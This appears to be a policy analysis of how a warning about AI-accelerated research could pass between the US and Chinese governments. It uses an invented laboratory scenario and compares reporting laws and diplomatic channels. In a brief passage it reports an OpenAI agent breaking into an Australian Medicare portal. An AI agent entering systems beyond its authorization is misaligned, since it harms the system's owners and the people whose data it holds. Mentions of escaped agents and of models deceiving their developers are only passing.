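In Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States to join China in guarding against AI's security risks and keeping people in control of the technology, according to a Rediff report citing Xinhua. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but he has also rejected any global regulation. In July he described AI as a race and said, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win."

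Xi's statements leave more room for a warning than Trump's do, but Xi also gives up less by making them. China is behind, so it would gain if fear of losing control slowed the Americans down. Trump's objection to global rules doesn't exclude a warning, because a message between two governments imposes no rules. But Beijing might reply by proposing joint limits or a role for the United Nations, which after the Geneva talks it called the main channel for governing AI. Trump's officials would probably see such a proposal as the global governance they oppose.

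Treasury Secretary Bessent's view may be a greater obstacle. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said that America's best protection against foreign AI was for its laboratories to keep "their substantial lead", and that "they are our shield", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). On that view, faster research at American companies makes the country safer and gives no reason for a warning. A Treasury official who proposed telling Beijing would first have to persuade Bessent that the acceleration was also a danger.

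### Would the forum outlast the two men?

The personal relationship between Trump and Xi probably helped keep the talks going through November. Two days after the new chip rule, Xi broke with nearly five decades of precedent by meeting Trump at the airport. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that Trump is "Xi's best option", because officials in Beijing think divisions inside his administration produced the latest restrictions (Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the two men's friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change the American decision to compete with China.

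Rapport between the leaders helps most when one of them can settle the matter himself, and Trump can't settle this one alone. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group said Democrats were signalling strongly that they would press for stricter chip controls. The trade truce runs out on 10 January. The AI talks depend on the trade consultations, so if the truce collapsed, the talks would be at risk even with both presidents still in office.

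Trump also has only about two years left in the White House. The Geneva talks lapsed after Biden's officials left because nobody arranged another meeting. The present dialogue could lapse in much the same way, since the public texts name no office or staff that a successor would inherit. The presidents' friendship could still be useful if they used it to set up a permanent staff with its own schedule. A new president could abolish that staff, but someone would have to decide to do it.

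### Can small exchanges build enough trust?

Several experts think trust will come from modest, repeated contact. The consultant George Chen said of the September meeting that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The experts VOA interviewed would count exchanging information about recent incidents and safety practices as a success, and Paul Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful even when tensions rise.

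Singer would begin with methods of testing models for extreme risks, including "red teams", whose members try to make a model misbehave. He would not share techniques that get a model to reveal sensitive data, or any specialist knowledge that could help someone misuse biology. The companies would help the American government decide what was safe to share.

Some Americans think this approach has already failed at least once. The 2015 cybersecurity agreement was also fairly narrow, and CNAS (2026) describes Beijing's compliance with it as poor. CNAS still favours talks because they let a government deliver firm messages. But if a government breaks a small promise, the two sides can end up trusting each other less than if they had promised nothing.

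Even if accident reports went well, only some of the trust they built would carry over to an acceleration warning. Ten honest reports would still help, because each side would know whom to call, how long the other took to reply and whether it misused the details.

But accident reports are easier to believe than a warning about acceleration. A government has little reason to invent an embarrassing break-in, and the victim can check its own records. The other side cannot check a claim that research has doubled in speed, and even ten honest accident reports would give it little reason to believe such a boast.

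Both countries want an escaped AI agent stopped, so a report of one gives them a reason to work together, whereas a government that learns the other side is pulling ahead has a reason to speed up. Practice with accident reports would therefore not show how either government behaves when their interests conflict in this way.

Exchanges about testing would be better practice. The two sides could start with published results on how well models do AI research, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Chinese experts could say what further evidence would convince them. Later, each side could describe an unpublished result in general terms, which would be stronger evidence of good faith because it would mean giving up some private information. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and proposes that the dialogue consider how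 fast AI development should go. The governments are unlikely to agree on that soon, but even a disagreement would show each side how the other reacts to hearing that it is behind.

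## How far would an acceleration warning travel today?

There is no public record of either government sending the other an acceleration warning, so the best available test is an invented case that uses real laws, offices and forums. Suppose an American laboratory completes a long measurement on Monday 7 December 2026, comparing teams that use its newest internal model with similar teams that do not. It finds that AI doubles the speed of its research and that the effect has lasted three months. The work has harmed nobody, and no model has escaped.

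The closest real event is METR's public assessment of Anthropic in November, and there is no sign that Washington sent Beijing a message about it. The fictional laboratory keeps its result private, so Beijing would learn of it only through a warning, a leak or a spy.

### What the laboratory would have to report

The laboratory has noticed the acceleration, which is the first of the six steps. The federal government must learn of it next, but no federal rule requires the laboratory to report it.

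California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to creating a legal duty to warn about acceleration. It requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen models or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophe, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but it does not cover a doubling of research speed.

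SB 53 also makes developers send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The laboratory might mention the doubling in that summary if it regards speed as a catastrophic risk. But the summary would go to a state agency that deals mostly with wildfires and earthquakes, which would not have to forward it to Washington. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but a speed-up without an accident would probably not count as one either.

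The White House accord of September 2026 applies nationally, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it and promised to monitor their models' capabilities "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). "Areas like" could include AI research automation, but the quoted commitments do not mention it. Each company's internal team and outside auditor report to a committee of its own board. The accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

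CNA (2026) reported that the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for monitoring their models by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. So on 7 December the fictional laboratory may not yet have an auditor who could ask about research speed.

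Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary federal review of certain advanced models before release, according to PPC Land (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, Fortune (2026) reported, so a laboratory might well take part. But the review applies only when a developer plans to release a model, and the model that doubles the pace of research may be one that only employees use.

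The federal testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. Its staff could probably understand the laboratory's figures better than anyone else in the government, but the laboratory has no duty to call them.

China's reporting deadlines are much shorter. Under Cyberspace Administration rules in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. The rules apply to events that damage networks or data, so they do not cover a successful research programme.

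| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Does it cover the doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, incidents | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception | State emergency office, within 15 days | No |
| California, internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk | The same office, about every three months | Only if the company treats speed as such a risk |
| New York, from January 2027 | A safety incident | The state, within 72 hours | Probably not |
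| White House accord | Findings by internal teams and auditors | The company's own board | Not expressly |
| June 2026 order | A planned release | Federal reviewers | Only if the company volunteers it |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Damage to networks or data | Cyberspace Administration, within hours | No |

The laboratory would probably tell someone in Washington anyway, because it would want help protecting the model from spies and its executives already meet officials often. But it would choose when to do so, whom to tell and how much detail to give, and it might describe the result as good news.

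### Twelve weeks to report a break-in

The Australian break-in shows how slowly even a simple report can travel. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. Australia heard on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in and between ten days and nearly six weeks after OpenAI found out.

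The news concerned a single event and was going to an American ally. The fictional laboratory has an advantage over OpenAI because it knows about its acceleration on the first day. But it waited three months to be sure the effect was real, and its news has to reach a rival through a government that may not want to pass it on. If that took another twelve weeks, Beijing would hear on 1 March 2027. By then the laboratory would have done as much research as it could do in about 24 weeks without AI.

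### Would Washington tell Beijing?

The warning is most likely to stop at the third step, the decision to tell the other side. If the laboratory called CAISI in mid-December and the news reached the White House by Christmas, whoever proposed a warning would still have to persuade Treasury Secretary Bessent, who sees the American laboratories' lead as protection. The June order makes this harder because one of its aims, according to the summary in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". A lawyer would soon raise that aim with any official who drafted a message to Beijing about a secret American advance.

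Several departments would also want a say in any warning. In November, the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department could not agree on the scope of a memorandum about military crises, according to an *SCMP* report cited by Kommersant. An acceleration warning could be harder to agree on because, unlike the memorandum, it might contain a company's secrets.

The best argument for telling Beijing is that it might otherwise misread American intentions. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS write that system failures "may increasingly be seen as hostile intent". Beijing could misread a success too, especially if the laboratory suddenly tightened its security. The White House might send the warning if it already had signs that Beijing suspected hostile intent, but otherwise it would probably wait.

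### Who would understand it in Beijing?

If Washington does decide to send the warning, a good message could be short. American officials could write that research at one American company is now about twice as fast as it would be without AI, that nothing has gone wrong, and that the United States proposes a meeting of technical staff from both sides within two weeks. The proposal matters because without it, Chinese officials would have to guess what the Americans wanted.

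Several bodies in China could understand a warning about AI acceleration. Shanghai AI Lab has built tests for extreme risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together research institutes that know the subject, and TC260, the standards committee, has already written about AI that accelerates its own development. The Ministry of Science and Technology could call on any of them, but none is known to receive messages from Washington.

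Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the talks and can reach Xi. Wang Yi's party office coordinates foreign policy, while the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry can give orders to Chinese companies. A warning would therefore probably reach an official who could act on it but could not judge the evidence, and who would need to find a scientist cleared to read it. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, both governments were still in the early stages of recruiting such experts.

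### Five ways to send it

There may be nobody to receive a warning sent through the incident channel, which looks like the obvious route, because neither government has named staff for it. Experts' proposals for the channel also focus on emergencies. A group of American and Chinese security specialists warned in September that an AI system interfering with nuclear command could leave a government minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which The Straits Times quotes, also concerns agents that break into sensitive systems. A channel for such cases needs duty officers who can tell a malfunction from an attack. These officers would have little reason to know how a laboratory measures research speed, and they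 might log an American warning about acceleration as "no incident".

The AI Dialogue would suit the message better. Bessent could give it to He Lifeng in person and bring a specialist from CAISI to explain it. But the next session has no public date. The trade truce also expires on 10 January, so a message in the first days of January would look like a bargaining move.

A leaders' call is the fastest way to reach someone who can act. Trump and Xi also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, so Trump could raise the subject face to face. But he might present it as a boast, since he has described AI as a race that somebody will win. If he said "our companies are now twice as fast," Xi would get the correct figure but hear it as a claim about who is winning. The boast could still work as a warning if Xi ordered his staff to find out what Trump meant and a Chinese technical team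 then called CAISI with questions.

The IDAIS scientists probably would not know about an acceleration, though they would understand the news at once if they heard it. Even if the laboratory or the US government cleared Yoshua Bengio to discuss it with Andrew Yao, Yao would still have to persuade a Chinese official that Bengio, a professor in Montreal, was relaying a message the US government backed. The group last met in April 2026 and, judging by the past gaps between its meetings, might not meet again until early 2027.

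The other unofficial talks have better links to governments. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams meet about twice a year, so the next round could be soon. Former officials there could tell Chinese scholars that a serious message was coming, but they could not send it themselves. In an essay that also praises unofficial talks, Sullivan writes that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement".

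A combination of channels would probably work best. Bessent could deliver the warning through the AI Dialogue, Trump could mention it to Xi so that He Lifeng had permission to respond, and two or three scientists with clearance could answer technical questions by phone. If everything went well, the White House might decide in early January, He Lifeng might receive the message in the middle of the month, and Beijing might reply by the end of January. The reply would come nearly eight weeks after the measurement, soon enough to be useful.

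The reply might still disappoint the Americans. Beijing would ask about computing power, which Washington might refuse to discuss. Chinese leaders could sensibly order their own laboratories to measure their research speed, but they could also give those laboratories more money and chips, or propose joint limits that Washington would reject.

### What if the laboratory were Chinese?

Now suppose that a Chinese company makes the same measurement on the same day, although in practice it might not make it at all. The research group Concordia counted only five of ten leading Chinese developers that published safety evaluation results alongside any model release over the past year, Jewish World Review reports. Those results concern safety, not research speed, but a company that doesn't publish them is unlikely to have outsiders checking its research speed.

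The news would probably reach the Chinese government sooner than it would reach the American government in the first case. China doesn't require companies to report it either, but its regulators can demand information from them, and a company that depends on state support for chips and electricity has good reasons to advertise its progress.

The third would be harder, because a Chinese doubling would threaten the lead that makes American officials willing to talk. Chinese leaders would expect tighter chip controls in response, and questions from Washington about whether the company had smuggled its chips or copied an American model. China's secrecy laws would discourage any official from suggesting the idea, and Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer that Washington keep underestimating them.

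If Beijing did send the warning, Washington could assess it fairly well. CAISI tests advanced models, the National Security Agency studies how Chinese companies build theirs, and engineers at the American laboratories could say within days whether the claim was plausible. Those who could act on it include the president, Bessent, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department. Beijing would surely notice that CAISI, the office best able to understand its warning, is part of Commerce, which licenses chip exports and so is best placed to punish China for it.

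A warning about AI acceleration is unlikely to leave either country, and less likely to leave China than the United States. If American intelligence discovered an acceleration in China first, American officials would treat Beijing's silence as concealment.

### How the forums compare

The ratings below are judgements about the invented case as of early December 2026. Those for the incident channel could change quickly if the governments announced who would staff it.

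| Forum | Trust | Access | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Low: no known use, and Chinese commentators fear that Washington will define incidents to suit itself | Low: neither government has named who answers | Low: it may not be operating yet |
| AI Dialogue | Low to medium: the September texts match, but new American chip restrictions followed within two months | Medium: its leaders can reach both presidents, but have no known technical staff | Low to medium: it survived the autumn's disputes, but has one confirmed session and depends on trade talks |
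| Leaders' call | Medium: Trump and Xi get on well, but neither is known to have told the other anything sensitive about AI | Medium: both can act at once, but neither can judge the evidence alone | Low: it depends on two men, and Chinese leaders have refused calls in past crises |
| IDAIS | Medium: members trust each other's technical judgement, but cannot share company secrets | Low: few members work at leading laboratories, and none can commit a government | Medium: five meetings through a change of president, but no procedure for urgent ones |
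| Brookings–Tsinghua and similar talks | Medium: years of private exchanges, though participants assume that someone is collecting intelligence | Low to medium: former officials can brief old colleagues, but few participants would know of an acceleration | Medium to high: 14 rounds since 2019, though six months can pass between them |

### The proposed repairs and what they would cost

Chinese negotiators and unofficial participants have told Yuyuan Tantian that they want the two sides to classify AI risks and agree on grades, so that "major risk" and "serious loss of control" mean the same thing in both capitals. A scale for acceleration might, for example, call for a mention at the next meeting when AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, a formal notice at 2 times and a call between leaders at 5 times. Any such scale would put the fictional laboratory's result in a category, so the Chinese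 official who received it would know how worried to be.

The drawback of grades is that people can argue about how they are measured. METR's figure for the pace of progress at Anthropic could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3. If estimates of AI's effect on research were as uncertain, a government with a threshold of 2 could not tell whether a company had crossed it. A company that wanted to avoid attention could pick a method that gave an estimate of 1.9.

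Notice thresholds also need deadlines. Yuyuan Tantian lists how quickly each side must report, what it must share and what happens if it fails. The Medicare case shows why it matters when the time limit starts. A 15-day limit counted from the break-in would have expired on 3 July, weeks before OpenAI knew about the break-in. With a limit counted from discovery, the 10 September notice would have been on time only if OpenAI had found out on or after 26 August.

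Penalties for missing a reporting deadline could backfire. A victim can often prove that a break-in went unreported, but hardly anyone outside a laboratory can prove that the laboratory hid a speed-up, so the penalties would mainly punish failures to report accidents. A company that must report every measurement of its research speed also has a reason to stop measuring. Requiring measurements on a fixed schedule would solve that, but companies would have to pay for them, and each result would be another secret to protect.

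VOA quotes Paul Triolo as saying the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. In the invented case, a named specialist in Beijing could have told He Lifeng's office within a day what a doubling meant. The two countries could also learn from the nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. On 11 September 2001 the United States used them to reassure the Kremlin that its heightened defences were not aimed at Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. An acceleration warning might likewise concern something alarming that posed no threat to the recipient. The council suggests that China could set up its own centre, and notes that China has resisted new agreements on notifying missile launches but voluntarily gave notice of tests in 2024 and 2026.

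People who understand AI research are scarce, and to staff a channel both governments would have to take them away from other work and reveal their identities to the other side's intelligence service. Experts would not be enough if, like the Chinese staff on the defence telephone link, they needed permission for every sensitive answer. Each government would have to authorise its staff in advance to confirm receipt of a warning and ask questions.

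Drills would be easier to arrange. Each side could send the other a practice notice every month, and twice a year the notice could describe an acceleration in an unnamed country. A drill that only checked whether the phone worked would prove little, because test calls on the earlier lines also went well. The drill should include a question that the recipient can't answer without consulting a superior, with a time limit for the reply. The drawback is that each government would see how the other makes decisions and where it hesitates. Either could use that knowledge in a real crisis, although both would also learn which delays are normal and need not alarm them.

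Several experts trust routine contact more than equipment. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking". Godek and Elmgren would model a standing dialogue on the military maritime talks, which have lasted because they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. ChinaTalk suggests a working group that starts by sharing low-risk information and gradually takes up more technical subjects. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation. If officials had compared measurements of research speed every two months since the summer, the fictional laboratory's doubling would be the next figure in a series, which is much easier to believe than a sudden announcement.

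The objection to routine exchanges is that they may lead to enforceable limits. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports channels for managing crises but warns against such a drift, because other countries could use the limits to catch up with the United States. It points out that the Washington Naval Treaty also started with talks. Some treaties do begin this way, but a notice about research speed does not limit anyone. The larger risk is probably leakage, because China would learn from regular figures which months had gone well and perhaps which new model had made the difference.

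None of these repairs would help if the laboratory never reported to the American government, so domestic reporting has to come first, as Triolo said of accidents. In a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because incident notices work only after something has gone wrong. Duties that begin shortly before release would come too late for the fictional laboratory, whose model is already doing research inside the company.

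A reporting duty could start fairly soon in California or under the White House accord. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act first while the federal government moves slowly. California already collects summaries about the internal use of models, so it could also ask about research speed, though it would still need to pass the answer to Washington. The accord's signatories have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for internal controls. They could include a regular measurement of how much AI speeds up their research, with a copy for CAISI, without any new law. The companies would be giving the government a number that might later justify regulating them, and they would want a firm promise about who else could see it.
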